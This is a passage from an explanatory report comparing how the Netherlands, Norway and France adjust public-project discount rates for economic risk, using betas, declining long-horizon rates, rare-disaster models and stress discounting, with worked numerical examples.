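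In 2020 the next group tied the exceptions to individual costs and benefits instead of policy fields. Fixed costs that nobody can recover by selling or repurposing the asset got a beta of 0.8. Benefits that depend strongly and non-linearly on economic growth got a beta of 1.2. This solved the problem with upkeep, since analysts now discounted a road's fixed costs at a lower rate than its benefits. Education lost its special rate. The group kept the price increase for nature, but analysts now had to add it to the benefits instead of adjusting the discount rate.

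KiM could not reconstruct where the values of 0.8 and 1.2 had come from. They were expert judgement, and KiM found no affordable way to replace them with estimates. It said that any other value, including 1, would be equally open to criticism, and recommended that analysts show results with and without the special betas.

The 2025 group kept 0.8 and raised 1.2 to 1.5. Finance minister Eelco Heinen told parliament on 31 October that the cabinet accepted all the group's recommendations (Ministerie van Financiën, *Aanbiedingsbrief en kabinetsreactie werkgroep discontovoet*, 2025). The new rates became compulsory on 1 January 2026, though analysts who had already started had until 1 April to finish under the old rules. The cabinet fixed the rates for five years. It will reconsider them earlier if the real risk-free interest rate moves by more than 1.5 percentage points within four years, or if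 a committee reviewing pension fund assumptions in 2027 changes its view of investment returns.

### How the working group sets the level

The Dutch standard rate is an estimate of the return households require on their own wealth. If the state takes money from households for a dike, they give up the return they could have earned with it, so the dike should earn at least as much. CPB, the government's economic research bureau, calculated the estimate for the 2025 group and included the savings households hold through pension funds.

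| | Billion euros | Required return after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 2,505 | 2.7% |
| Shares | 938 | 3.7% |
| Bonds | 1,227 | 0.6% |
| Other assets | 812 | 3.7% |
| Debts | −989 | 1.6% |
| Net wealth | 4,493 | 2.8% |

The returns on property and shares come from the assumptions that pension funds must use. CPB varied these and other inputs and got rates between 1.8 and 3.8 percent. A second method, based on the return investors require from an average Dutch company, gave 3.2 percent. For the risk-free rate, the Dutch central bank subtracted expected inflation from the 30-year interest rate in swap markets. The result averaged about zero over a year.

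The risk premium of 2.8 percent is the difference between the return on household wealth and this risk-free rate. It is about twenty times the premium that the simple consumption model gives for the Netherlands with γ = 2.

The premium is also the extra return on property and shares, not on an asset with a beta of one. If those assets together react more strongly to the economy than consumption does, as shares alone do, the Dutch formula exaggerates the effect of beta in both directions, and so exaggerates the extra value of insurance.

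The Ramsey rule serves only as a check. The group combined low values for impatience (0), growth (0.5 percent) and γ (1) to get a lower limit, and high values (2 percent, 1.5 percent and 2) to get an upper one. It also allowed for a 4 percent chance each year of a permanent 10 percent loss of output. This gave a range of 0.1 to 4.0 percent. All three standard rates since 2015 fall well inside it, as would almost any rate a government might consider today. The check would have ruled out the 5.5 percent rate that applied until 2015, but it cannot help choose between 2 and 3 percent.

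### Why economic risk hardly affects the standard rate

With γ = 2, as noted earlier, the risk premium for an average project cancels the precautionary reduction in the rate. The group's annex derives this by adding the premium for a beta of one to the extended Ramsey rule. Expected growth g is itself slightly higher when growth is uncertain, and equals μ + ½σ², where μ is the growth of median consumption. Filling this in gives

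standard rate = δ + γμ + ½γ(2 − γ)σ²

If γ is 2, the last term is zero and the rate is δ + 2μ, regardless of how uncertain growth is. Uncertainty raises the standard rate if γ is below 2 and lowers it if γ is above 2.

In the earlier example, consumption was either 120 or 80. The project with a beta of one paid 6 in good times and 4 in bad times, and was worth 5.2. Now suppose consumption is certain to be 98, the geometric mean of 120 and 80. An extra euro is then worth (98/100)^−2, or 1.04, so a benefit of 5 is again worth 5.2.

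Uncertainty does change the value of other projects. If consumption were certain, a benefit of 5 would be worth 5.2 whatever its beta. With consumption of 120 or 80, it is worth 5.6 at a beta of zero and 6.1 at a beta of minus one. In general, uncertainty changes a project's discount rate by γ(β − γ/2)σ². With γ = 2, the change is zero for an average project, which has a beta of one, −2σ² at a beta of zero and −4σ² at a beta of minus one. A government that misjudges economic risk can therefore still have roughly the right rate for an average road, but its rate for an emergency stockpile may be far off.

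The group adds that the result also holds for asymmetric and fat-tailed risks. Under its own formula, this is true for fat tails but not for asymmetry. At γ = 2 the skewness term does not drop out, and it lowers the standard rate when bad shocks are larger than good ones. The error hardly matters for the Dutch figures, because with a 4 percent chance of losing 10 percent of output, that term is about a thousandth of a percentage point. Such a risk affects the standard rate mainly by lowering expected growth by 0.4 points a year, which at γ = 2 reduces the rate by 0.8 points.

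### A lower rate after 35 years

The 2015 and 2020 working groups used the same rate at every horizon. The 2025 group introduced a lower rate for the distant future because of new evidence from housing markets.

In Britain, people can buy a home outright, as a freehold, or buy a lease of 99 to 999 years. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found in 2015 that homes with 100 years left on the lease sold for 10 to 15 percent less than identical freeholds. That gap is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home from year 100 onwards. Leases of more than 700 years sold for as much as freeholds, which suggests that buyers did not simply dislike leases. With rents growing at 0.7 percent a year, the gap implies a discount rate of about 2.6 percent beyond 100 years.

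The average return on property is much higher, at about 6 percent in a later study by the same three economists and two colleagues. If buyers discounted the distant future at 6 percent too, the use of a home from year 100 onwards would make up only about half a percent of its price. Studies of London, Hong Kong and Singapore also found that the required return is lower for longer horizons, but their estimates of the difference vary. In Hong Kong it was only half a percentage point.

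The group turned this into a Dutch rate using the British studies, which have the best data. Those studies suggest that the yearly return on property falls by 1 to 2.5 percentage points from year 35. Property makes up 56 percent of Dutch households' net wealth, so a 1.8-point fall in its return would lower the return on their total wealth by one point. The group had no long-run evidence for shares and other assets, and left their returns unchanged. It chose 35 years partly because reliable market data on the risk-free rate extend only a little beyond 30 years, and partly to keep the rate constant until 2060, when the official long-term scenarios end.

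If the return on property falls with the horizon, and the average is 2.7 percent, the rate should be higher than that in the early years and lower later. One of the group's illustrations starts at 3.4 percent and falls to 1.4 percent, which averages 2.8 percent for a project lasting 100 years. The group preferred to start at 2.8 percent for practical reasons, so the effective rate for a 100-year project is 2.5 percent. The new system is therefore somewhat more favorable to long-lived projects than the housing evidence implies it should be.

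A benefit or cost 150 years away now counts for about three times as much as it would at a constant 2.8 percent. The group gives the example of a project that costs 1,850 at the start, yields 100 a year for 30 years and nothing for the next 30, and then loses 20 a year forever. Its net present value is 25 at a constant 2.8 percent and −109 under the new rates.

With the lower rate, analysts also leave out more value when they stop counting after 100 years, as most in the Netherlands do. Under the new rates, about 15 percent of the value of a constant, perpetual benefit lies beyond that point. For unavoidable costs, the share is 23 percent.

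For projects with a low or negative beta, it matters whether the risk-free rate or the premium falls. The group kept the risk-free rate at zero for all horizons and lowered the premium from 2.8 to 1.8 percent after year 35. Property prices cannot be used to check this choice, because they reflect only the sum of the two. If the risk-free rate had fallen instead, the standard rate after year 35 would be the same, but the rate for a beta of minus one would be −3.8 percent instead of −1.8 percent. In theory, lasting uncertainty about growth lowers the risk-free rate and raises the premium, and the French proposals for the years after 2070 follow that pattern. The Dutch group asked for further research on how to combine this theory with the housing evidence.

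### A congestion beta from two growth scenarios

In practice the high rate applies to the time that people and freight save when a new road or railway removes a bottleneck. These savings are large if the economy booms, because traffic would have jammed without the extra capacity, but small if it stagnates, because the bottleneck may never develop. The benefits resemble a financial option that pays off only if an asset's price rises above a set level. One expert whom the 2025 group consulted used this comparison to argue that 1.2 was too low.

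The figure of 1.5 came from 16 estimates of congestion benefits in ten cost-benefit analyses of road projects. Analysts had calculated each benefit in two official scenarios, with economic growth of 2.0 and 1.1 percent a year. On average, the benefit was 2.7 times as large in the high-growth scenario as in the low-growth one. Growth was 1.8 times as high, and the group divided 2.7 by 1.8 to get 1.5.

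Beta relates a benefit to the level of consumption, but the group compared the benefit with the growth rate, so that quotient is not an elasticity. After 30 years, an economy that grows at 2.0 percent a year is 1.3 times as large as one that grows at 1.1 percent. If the benefit is then 2.7 times as large, its elasticity is ln 2.7 / ln 1.3, or about 3.7. The result also varies with the year of the comparison, from 5.6 after 20 years to 2.2 after 50, and it falls to 1.5 only after about 75.

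These figures are no better as estimates of beta. The scenarios differ in population as well as income, and more people cause more congestion even if nobody becomes richer. Beta is also meant to measure the response to unexpected shocks, which may differ from the response to decades of faster growth. A beta of 3.7 would put the discount rate above 10 percent, which nobody in the Dutch debate has proposed. The calculation supports the view that congestion benefits have a beta well above one, as the case of the eastern railway had already suggested, but it gives no particular reason to choose 1.5.

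The method fails for benefits with a low or negative beta. A benefit that is the same in both scenarios should have a beta of zero, but dividing 1 by 1.8 gives 0.56. A benefit that is half as large in the high scenario should have a negative beta, but the method gives 0.28. The method cannot give a positive benefit a beta below zero, so analysts could not use it to identify a project that works as insurance.

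### Both exceptions lower a project's value

The low rate applies only to costs. It covers construction, maintenance and necessary replacement if the state can hardly avoid paying for them once it has decided to build. The group mentions roads, dikes, locks, railways, energy networks and nuclear power stations. A lower discount rate makes these costs weigh more, so it does not help projects with little economic risk. The high rate applies only to benefits and makes them weigh less. The group notes that both 2020 exceptions reduced a project's net present value, but it kept them.

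The rule for costs is sound in theory. A cost that stays the same in a recession is a heavier burden than one that shrinks with the economy, so it should have a lower discount rate. The same reasoning applies to a benefit that stays the same in a recession, but analysts have to discount it at the standard rate.

Suppose a project that starts now commits the state to pay 100 million euros for maintenance in 30 years, and gives citizens a guaranteed benefit of 100 million in the same year. The two cancel out. Under the Dutch rule, however, the cost has a present value of 52 million and the benefit one of 44 million, so this part of the project shows a loss of 8 million.

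The table compares the official rule with what an analyst would get by applying the risk-free rate and the premium to each beta. Each amount is the present value, in millions of euros, of an expected 100 million in a project that starts now.

| Benefit or cost | Beta | Rule, 30 years | Formula, 30 years | Rule, 60 years | Formula, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less congestion | 1.5 | 29 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
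| Average benefit | 1 | 44 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| Unavoidable cost | 0.8 | 52 | 51 | 33 | 32 |
| Benefit unrelated to the economy | 0 | 44 | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Benefit somewhat larger in bad times | −0.5 | 44 | 153 | 24 | 205 |
| Benefit much larger in bad times | −1 | 44 | 234 | 24 | 425 |

The rule and the formula agree down to a beta of 0.8, apart from rounding. Below that, the official value of a benefit no longer changes with beta. At a beta of minus one, the formula gives more than five times the official value for a benefit 30 years away and 17 times for one 60 years away. These ratios would be smaller with a lower premium, and they assume that the expected benefit does not shrink as the country grows richer. Even for health, where the preliminary French estimate of beta was −0.24, the formula values a benefit 30 years away at 122 million euros, while the rule gives 44 million.

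The asymmetry can decide whether a project passes. A storm barrier might cost 250 million euros to build now and 10 million a year to maintain, and prevent an average of 18 million a year in damage for a century. If every item gets the standard rate, the project's net present value is 43 million. Under the official rule, only maintenance gets the low rate, and the net present value is −31 million. If the prevented damage had the same beta of 0.8 as the maintenance and got the same rate, the net present value would be 103 million. Some barriers should have a higher beta, since a richer country has more property to protect, but the rule has no category for a barrier whose benefits have a low beta, even when an analyst has good evidence for it.

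The burden of proof is also one-sided. Analysts must use the low rate for unavoidable costs and the high rate for congestion benefits unless they can justify the standard rate, in which case they must also show what difference the choice makes. Some analysts had argued with their clients about the low rate, and the 2025 group wanted the rules applied more uniformly. The rules have no matching procedure for an analyst who thinks a benefit should be discounted at less than the standard rate.

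The only way to avoid discounting a cost at the low rate is to leave the decision open. If a later stage of a project depends on how the economy or the underlying problem develops, analysts discount its costs at the standard rate until the government considers building it. A plan to raise a dike in 2075 only if the sea has risen enough therefore has a lower present cost than a firm commitment to raise it. This rule favors flexible plans, but it does not raise the value of the protection itself.

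A cautious finance ministry could defend the asymmetry on the grounds that betas are hard to estimate and that the sponsor of almost any project could think of a bad scenario in which it would be useful. A default beta of one for benefits prevents such claims from inflating a project's value. But a benefit's beta is no harder to estimate below one than above it, and the group was prepared to set a beta of 1.5 based on ten road studies and the advice of two experts.

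The risk-free rate of zero is a better reason for caution. At that rate, a certain benefit of one euro a year for ever has an infinite present value, and with a negative beta each later euro would count for more than the one before. The 2015 Werkgroep Discontovoet noticed this problem for risk-free streams and advised deeper analysis whenever one came up. A Dutch category for insurance would need either a limit on how far ahead analysts may count its benefits or a risk-free rate high enough to keep their present value finite.

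## Norway's return to a single rate, and whether project betas are workable

Norway also used to set higher discount rates for riskier projects, but it stopped. Until the 1990s it based its rate on the Ramsey rule. In 1967 the economist Leif Johansen assumed impatience of 1 percent, growth of 3 percent and a γ of 3, which gave a rate of 10 percent. The government adopted that rate in 1975 and cut it to 7 percent in 1978. In 1997 a public committee proposed deriving the rate from financial markets instead, because capital by then moved freely in and out of the country.

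The finance ministry put this into practice in 1999, with a risk-free rate of 3.5 percent and three risk classes at 4, 6 and 8 percent. A benefit of 100 million kroner due in 30 years was worth 31 million in the lowest class, 17 million in the middle one and 10 million in the highest. In 2005 the ministry lowered the risk-free rate to 2 percent and kept two classes, 4 percent for normal projects and 6 percent for those with a strong link to the economy. In both versions the lowest class was above the risk-free rate, so no class suited projects that act as insurance.

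The ministry wanted a separate calculation of risk for each large project, which by 2011 meant any project above 750 million kroner. Analysts were supposed to correct the costs and benefits for economic risk and then discount at the risk-free rate. They rarely managed the correction but used the risk-free rate anyway. A benefit of 100 million kroner in 30 years therefore counted as 55 million in most large projects and as 31 million in a normal small one.

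### Why the Hagen committee dropped the classes

In February 2011 the Norwegian government asked a committee under Kåre P. Hagen to review the rules, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Report on cost-benefit analysis* (2012). The committee's chapter on discounting, *The social discount rate*, accepts that a project's rate should in principle reflect its link to the economy, but raises practical objections. Many analysts had been unsure how to assign projects to classes, and their choices could seem "somewhat arbitrary". The data were poor, and small changes in them altered the results. The committee also feared that people with an interest in a project would use any freedom over the discount rate to get the answer they wanted.

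In 2005, Minken, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, recommended discount rates of 4.5 percent for roads and railways and 5 percent for ports and airports, but warned that these figures depended heavily on his data. The transport ministry settled on 4.5 percent for all transport projects.

The committee also had theoretical objections, but these applied to the model Norway had chosen, the capital asset pricing model. This model measures a project's risk against the return on all the assets investors can hold. It covers a single period and assumes that people can trade all their wealth, although much of a nation's wealth, such as its workers' future earnings, has no market. The consumption-based model behind the French formula avoids both problems, but it faces the same shortage of data.

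The committee recommended a rate of 4 percent for the first 40 years, 3 percent until year 75 and 2 percent after that. The finance ministry (Finansdepartementet) issued new rules in April 2014 in the circular *Prinsipper og krav ved utarbeidelse av samfunnsøkonomiske analyser mv* (2014), which replaced the one from 2005.

A single rate still implies a beta. The committee put the return on an average project financed through the stock market at 6 percent and the risk-free rate at 2.5 percent. It judged that an ordinary public project was somewhat closer to a government bond than to such an investment, so it chose 4 percent. That rate gives every project a beta of 0.43 relative to the stock market. The American budget office used nearly the same beta, 0.45, for its default rate in 2023.

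The premium in the Norwegian rate falls from 1.5 points to 1 and then to zero. In setting this decline, the committee drew on a model by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which part of a benefit moves in proportion to consumption and the rest is unrelated to it. If 43 percent of the benefit is discounted at 6 percent and the rest at 2.5 percent, the first part shrinks to almost nothing over a century, so the combined rate falls from 4 percent to about 3 percent. The committee's own rates average 3.1 percent over the same period. But the model only covers betas between zero and one, so it leaves out benefits that are larger in bad times.

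The committee did say that analysts should use a lower rate for measures that "quite obviously" had low or negative economic risk. Its example was labour market programmes, which help most when unemployment is high. It did not say how much lower the rate should be.

### The case for one rate

The Danish finance ministry, Finansministeriet, also recommends 4, 3 and 2 percent, and argues that using one set of rates for all projects gives a consistent basis for comparing them. Consistency has limited value if the projects differ in risk. Ease of use is a better argument, because an outsider can check in a minute whether an analyst applied the right rate but may need weeks to check a beta.

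The quality of the estimates matters more. Suppose that true betas average one and typically differ from it by 0.63, the spread that Gollier found among American industries. If analysts' estimates have a typical error of 0.9, assuming a beta of one is more accurate than using the estimates unadjusted. Moving about a third of the way from one towards the estimate is better still, and cuts the typical error to about 0.5. Even poor estimates therefore justify a small adjustment. For example, an estimate of minus one half would give a working beta of plus one half.

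This works only if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Lobbying is the more serious objection because it can bias them in one direction. Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025), in *Stress discounting*, say that sectors with high betas resist the adjustment because they lose from it, and that powerful sectors that know how to estimate betas can exploit flexible rules. Gollier adds, from personal experience, that lobbies for high-beta sectors have periodically tried to bring back a single rate in France, or to shrink the risk premium by citing the equity premium puzzle. So a single rate also has interest groups behind it. A ministry can prevent sponsors from choosing their own project's beta by publishing one for each sector, although the sectors will then lobby over the published betas.

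Such a list can be useful even if it is imprecise. In their working paper *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) compared yearly output by sector with American GDP since 1997 and got a beta of 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals. The official French values for rail run from 1.1 to 1.7, and Gollier estimated 0.02 for healthcare from share prices. With these betas, 100 million euros of rail benefits in 30 years is worth 19 to 37 million today under the French formula, and the same amount of hospital benefits is worth 69 to 85 million. The estimates for each sector differ a good deal, but the rail and hospital ranges are far apart.

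The hospital figures are weaker, because neither output nor share prices measure what treatment is worth to patients. The Hagen committee itself wanted analysts to increase the value of a saved life in line with GDP per head, which raises the beta of health measures.

### What ignoring beta might cost

Gollier has tried to calculate what a country loses by using a single rate. In his model, identical people decide each year how much of their wealth to consume and which projects to fund with the rest. Projects last one year and differ in their expected return, which averages 3 percent, and in their sensitivity to a shock that hits the whole economy. Each project can absorb only limited capital, so people must fund many. There is a 1.7 percent chance each year of a catastrophe, which reduces consumption by 19.5 percent on average. Gollier chose these values, with a γ of 3, to make the model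 roughly reproduce American interest rates, growth and risk premiums.

The best rule in this economy is to fund every project whose expected return exceeds 0.86 percent plus 2.22 percent times its sensitivity. The table compares this rule with three ways of using a single rate.

| Rule | Average sensitivity of funded projects | Expected return | Volatility of growth | Loss of permanent consumption |
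|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate adjusted for risk | 0.80 | 4.43% | 2.76% | none |
| Everyone uses 3.06% | 1.00 | 4.64% | 3.46% | 15% |
| One investor uses 3.08%, the others adjust for risk | 1.00 | 4.65% | 3.44% | 27% |
| Everyone uses the risk-free rate, and 60% of the projects that pass get funds | 1.00 | 3.65% | 5.81% | 45% |

At a single rate of 3.06 percent, people fund about as many projects as under the best rule, but they choose different ones. They accept a project with a sensitivity of 2 and a return of 4 percent, which is too low for its risk, and reject one with no sensitivity and a return of 2 percent, even though it would have made the economy safer. In the last row, the risk-free rate is so low that people cannot afford all the projects that pass, and the ones they fund are picked at random.

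The loss estimates are fragile. The discount rates in the second and third rows differ by only 0.02 percentage points, yet the loss rises from 15 to 27 percent, because the discount rate in the model also determines how much people save. Below 3 percent, the lone investor would have to invest more than all their wealth, and above 3.09 percent they would save too little to sustain any positive level of consumption. A government sets its budget separately from its discount rate, so it does not face these limits.

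In Gollier's tests, the 27 percent figure rises to 50 percent if the projects' sensitivities vary twice as much, and falls to 9 percent if their expected returns do, because choosing projects with high returns then matters more than avoiding risk. He considers both variants unrealistic because they match market data less well. The loss would be small if the risk premium were about 0.2 percent, as the simple consumption model gives, because a single rate and an adjusted one would then select nearly the same projects.

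Two other assumptions make the estimate hard to apply to a finance ministry. In the model, the single rate applies to all investment, private as well as public. A ministry's rate covers only a small part of a country's investment, so the loss from using a single rate is correspondingly smaller. The model also assumes that people know every project's sensitivity exactly, so the 15 percent is the value of perfect betas, whereas the Hagen committee's complaint was that analysts had poor ones. Gollier's result is good evidence that the wrong mix of projects can cause large losses, but it doesn't show whether Norway's risk classes were worth keeping.

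The Norwegian reform looks better when compared with earlier practice. Norway had a system of adjusted rates, but analysts hardly used it for the largest projects. Most analysts of large projects used the risk-free rate, the most costly rule in the table. The committee's new rate includes an average premium, which corresponds to the least costly of the three single-rate rules.

### What economists recommend

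The survey in which three quarters of economists favoured adjusting discount rates for risk took place in February and March 2021. Gollier and colleagues invited 5,392 people from the top tenth of RePEc, an online index of economic research, and 948 answered at least the first question. Support was a little higher among specialists in finance and macroeconomics, at 79 percent, but no higher in France than elsewhere.

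The economists who favoured an adjustment then gave the rates they would use for a benefit ten years away. The averages were 3.38 percent for railways, 2.79 percent for hospitals, 2.28 percent for climate measures and 2.30 percent for a risk-free benefit. Of these economists, 58 percent said hospitals and railways should have the same rate.

The economists' discount rate is 0.59 percentage points higher for railways than for hospitals. With the paper's betas of 2.27 for railways and −0.32 for hospitals, this implies a risk premium of 0.23 percent, about a ninth of the French one. At the economists' rates, a benefit of 100 million euros in ten years is worth 72 million today if it comes from a railway and 76 million if it comes from a hospital. The French formula with the same betas gives 57 and 95 million. The economists also put the hospital rate above the risk-free rate, although a negative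 beta should put it below. They chose these rates during a pandemic, which clearly showed the value of hospitals in bad times.

Gollier and colleagues call this the discounting premium puzzle. They suggest that respondents may not have known how strongly such projects respond to the economy, or may have favoured health and climate measures for other reasons. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023), in a summary of the published article, add that respondents may have followed their own ethical views instead of market prices, or allowed for the political influence of transport ministries and lobbies. Lack of knowledge plausibly explains part of the puzzle, since respondents rated their familiarity with social discounting at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

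The three-quarters majority also supports a vaguer position than the French rule. Only a third of those who wanted an adjustment, or about a quarter of everyone who completed the survey, would make it proportional to a project's beta. The rest of the majority agree with the principle, which the Hagen committee also accepted, but leave open how to apply it.

### A benefit that nobody has observed

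Analysts usually estimate a beta by comparing past benefits, output or share prices with economic growth. They cannot do this for a stockpile of medicine against a disease that has never spread. The stockpile would have prevented no illness in any past boom or recession, so its past benefits are all zero and a regression on them cannot produce a beta. Better economic data would not help, because there are no past outbreaks to compare with it.

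An analyst can still argue that the medicine, like a stock of masks, would be most useful when the country is poorer. The Norwegian committee's exception requires only that this be obvious, which is easier to argue than a specific number. Using the committee's risk-free rate of 2.5 percent, the analyst would value 100 million kroner in 30 years at 48 million instead of 31 million. France would apply its default beta of one, and the Netherlands its standard rate.

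For a benefit in the near future, beta may not be the main uncertainty. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the yearly chance of an event that has never happened, and the expected benefit changes by the same factor. If the French formula stayed the same after 2070, changing beta from one to minus one would change a benefit's present value by a factor of ten or more only if the benefit were at least 58 years away. A ministry deciding on a stockpile for the next decade should therefore put most of its effort into estimating the probability, but for a structure meant to last a century, beta deserves as much attention.

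Cherbonnier and colleagues propose a way to value such projects without a beta. The analyst estimates the benefit in one normal and one catastrophic economic scenario, discounts each at the rate that fits growth in that scenario, and averages the two values, weighted by probability. If the ministry sets the scenarios, sponsors cannot choose ones that favour their project. They must still estimate what the project would be worth in the catastrophe, which depends on what caused it. A stock of medicine is worth a great deal if the economy collapses because of an epidemic and very little if it collapses because the banks fail, so the analyst also needs to know how likely each cause is.

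## Projects that pay in disasters: France's nuclear waste repository

Nuclear waste stored at the surface is safe as long as someone guards and repairs the building. An ordinary recession does not interrupt this work, but the collapse of a state might. A deep repository that needs no guards is therefore worth about as much in a recession as in a boom, and far more after a collapse.

A single beta cannot describe a benefit that rises only in disasters, because it implies that each 1 percent fall in consumption changes the benefit by the same percentage, however large the total fall. Suppose a measure is worth 1 million euros a year in booms and recessions alike, but 10 million if consumption halves. An analyst who estimates beta from ordinary years gets zero and misses the insurance value. Fitting one beta to both the normal year and the collapse gives −3.3, which wrongly implies that a 3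 percent recession makes the measure 10 percent more valuable.

The linear formula can also misprice a project whose beta is known. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Cherbonnier and colleagues consider a project that pays 2 if consumption grows by 2 percent over the year and 4 if it falls by 28 percent. The fall has a probability of 2.3 percent, and the project's beta is −1.96. With a risk-free rate of 1 percent and a premium of 2 percent, the formula gives a discount rate of −2.9 percent, but the exact rate is −5.25 percent. Using the exact rate raises the project's value by only 2 percent over one year, but a gap of that size would double the value over 30 years.

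### How rare disasters raise the price of risk

Ordinary fluctuations in consumption produce a risk premium of only 0.1 or 0.2 percent. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) added disasters to the model. In its model, output follows a steady trend with small, normally distributed shocks, but each year it also has a small probability p of dropping at once by a fraction b. Thomas Rietz had proposed the idea in 1988, but most economists thought it required disasters that were implausibly frequent or large.

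Barro found 60 cases in which GDP per head fell by 15 percent or more, in 35 countries over the twentieth century. That is a probability of 1.7 percent per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent. The largest, 64 percent, occurred in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

For a benefit with a beta of one, his model gives

risk premium = γσ² + p × (E[(1 − b)^−γ] − E[(1 − b)^(1−γ)] − E[b])

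The first term is the premium for ordinary fluctuations, and the rest is the premium for disasters. The factor (1 − b)^−γ is the value of an extra euro after a disaster divided by its value before. With a γ of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 percent, ordinary fluctuations contribute 0.16 percentage points and the 60 historical disasters contribute 5.7. Barro also assumed that governments partly default on their debt in 40 percent of disasters. This makes government bills risky too and shrinks the gap between the returns on shares and bills to 3.6 percentage points, about half of what he observed in the G7 countries.

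Most of the premium comes from the deepest collapses. After a fall of 29 percent, an extra euro is worth 3.9 times as much as before. Averaged over all 60 disasters, it is worth 7.7 times as much, and the ten worst account for two thirds of that average. The premium is just as sensitive to γ. With a γ of 2, the same disasters give a premium of 1.1 percent, about half the French figure.

The model treats a decline over several years as a single drop that the economy never makes up. Later models, which Barro and Ursua (2011) survey in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, include recoveries. A recovery reduces the economic loss from a disaster, which matters most for benefits that arrive long afterwards.

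### Why collapse matters most for distant benefits

Bad outcomes can dominate the value of a distant benefit even if sudden disasters are impossible, because many small shocks can add up to a collapse. Martin (2012), in *On the Valuation of Long-Dated Assets*, simulated 400 possible histories of an investment in American shares over 250 years. In each, he multiplied the return by the value of an extra dollar to investors at the time. If the shares are fairly priced, this product averages exactly 1 over all possible histories. After 250 years it was above 1 in only two of the 400, but in one it had risen past 2,700. Nearly all the value came from a few histories in which the economy did terribly, so an analyst who looked only at typical histories would think the investment almost worthless.

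Martin applies this to a complaint by the investor Warren Buffett about the standard formula for pricing options. The formula prices insurance against a fall in share prices over 100 years at 2.5 million dollars per billion of cover, which Buffett thought far too much. He put the chance of a fall at 1 percent and its average size at 50 percent, which gives an expected payout of 5 million dollars a century later. Martin replies that Buffett neglects the most extreme scenarios, which largely determine the price. He advises analysts of long-lived public projects to give special attention to worst cases.

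Some projects keep only part of their benefit in a catastrophe. Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, puts the discount rate at about 1 percent for benefits unrelated to the economy and about 7 percent for benefits that fully share its risk. His model, on which Norway's Hagen committee drew, averages the two discount factors (the present value of one future euro at each rate) rather than the rates themselves.

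Suppose half of an expected benefit of 100 million euros belongs to each type. If the benefit is due in ten years, it is worth 71 million today, an effective discount rate of 3.5 percent. If it is due in 100 years, it is worth 18.5 million, an effective rate of 1.7 percent. Discounting the 100-year benefit at the average of the two types' rates, 4 percent, would give only 2 million. At still longer horizons, the effective rate approaches 1 percent.

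This suits a project that still works after a catastrophe, but not one that is worth more because of it.

### Stress discounting, step by step

Stress discounting, which averages a project's present values in a normal and a catastrophic scenario, can value both kinds of project. The ministry gives each scenario a probability and a path for consumption. Since growth within a scenario is certain, the Ramsey rule needs no correction for risk, and the discount rate is simply impatience plus γ times growth. Cherbonnier and colleagues illustrate the method with zero impatience, a γ of 2 and these figures:

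| | Normal scenario | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 95.64% | 4.36% |
| Immediate change in consumption | none | −50% |
| Yearly growth afterwards | 2% | 0.2% |
| Discount rate | 4% | 0.4% |
| Multiplier for benefits | 1 | 4 |

The multiplier is (½)^−2, or four, because consumption has halved. The full formula is

present value = 95.64% × (normal benefits at 4%) + 4.36% × 4 × (catastrophe benefits at 0.4%)

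A project that costs 1 today and pays 3 in 50 years in either scenario has a benefit worth 0.41 today in the normal scenario and 9.8 in the catastrophe. The weighted average is 0.82, less than the cost, so the project fails. A second project with the same cost pays 2.9 in the normal scenario and 5.2 in the catastrophe, so its expected benefit is also 3. Its weighted average value today is 1.12, so it passes.

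The catastrophe's influence grows with the horizon because its discount rate is much lower than the normal scenario's. A euro in the catastrophe counts 4 times as much as a euro in the normal scenario at the start, 24 times as much after 50 years and 146 times as much after 100. At 100 years, the catastrophe accounts for 87 percent of the value of a guaranteed benefit, even though its probability is 4 percent.

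The next table gives the present value, in millions of euros, of an expected benefit of 100 million in 30 years.

| Benefit | Stress discounting | French formula |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of 1 | 34 | 39 |
| Unrelated to the economy | 44 | 70 |
| Beta of −1 | 74 | 127 |
| Only in the catastrophe | 355 | no beta |

Stress discounting adds less value to a project with a beta of minus one than the French formula does. But it can also value a project whose benefits come only in the catastrophe, and that value is very high.

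Cherbonnier and colleagues took the 50 percent fall from the range Barro observed. They chose the 4.36 percent probability, which is not a forecast, and the later growth rate so that the method would give a risk-free rate of 2 percent at 100 years and a risk premium of about 2 percent at 200 years. At Barro's frequency, a country has an 82 percent chance of at least one disaster in a century. Stress discounting replaces these repeated shocks with a single chance of a deeper one, which comes immediately and is followed by near-stagnation forever. Without lasting stagnation, the method could not produce the low rates that many economists recommend for the distant future.

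### How accurate two scenarios are

Cherbonnier and colleagues compared the method with Barro's model, in which a disaster can strike in any year, and with Martin's extension of that model, in which the disaster's size varies. For a benefit due in 15 years and betas from −1 to 3, the values differed by less than 10 percent. Adding ordinary fluctuations to the normal scenario made little difference.

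This test is little guide to projects that last for centuries. It stopped at 15 years because the two fuller models use the same discount rate at every horizon, while stress discounting is designed to use a lower rate for distant benefits. For benefits 100 years away, stress discounting gives a value 1.5 times that from Barro's model when beta is zero, and 2.3 times when beta is minus one.

The three economists also tested a third scenario, with a 16 percent chance of slow growth without a crash and a 0.6 percent chance of a crash followed by slow decline. The results hardly changed for positive betas, but the value of a benefit with a beta of minus one due in 40 years fell by about a third. Leaving out the third scenario is therefore least reliable for the projects with the most insurance value.

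Stress discounting may still be better than a single rate. Under it, a benefit in 15 years with a beta of minus one, which would be worth 1 euro at today's income, is valued at 0.71 euros. If growth is certain to be 2 percent, the same benefit is valued at 0.44 euros with the British rate of 3.5 percent and 0.84 euros with the French formula.

### Burying the waste or guarding it

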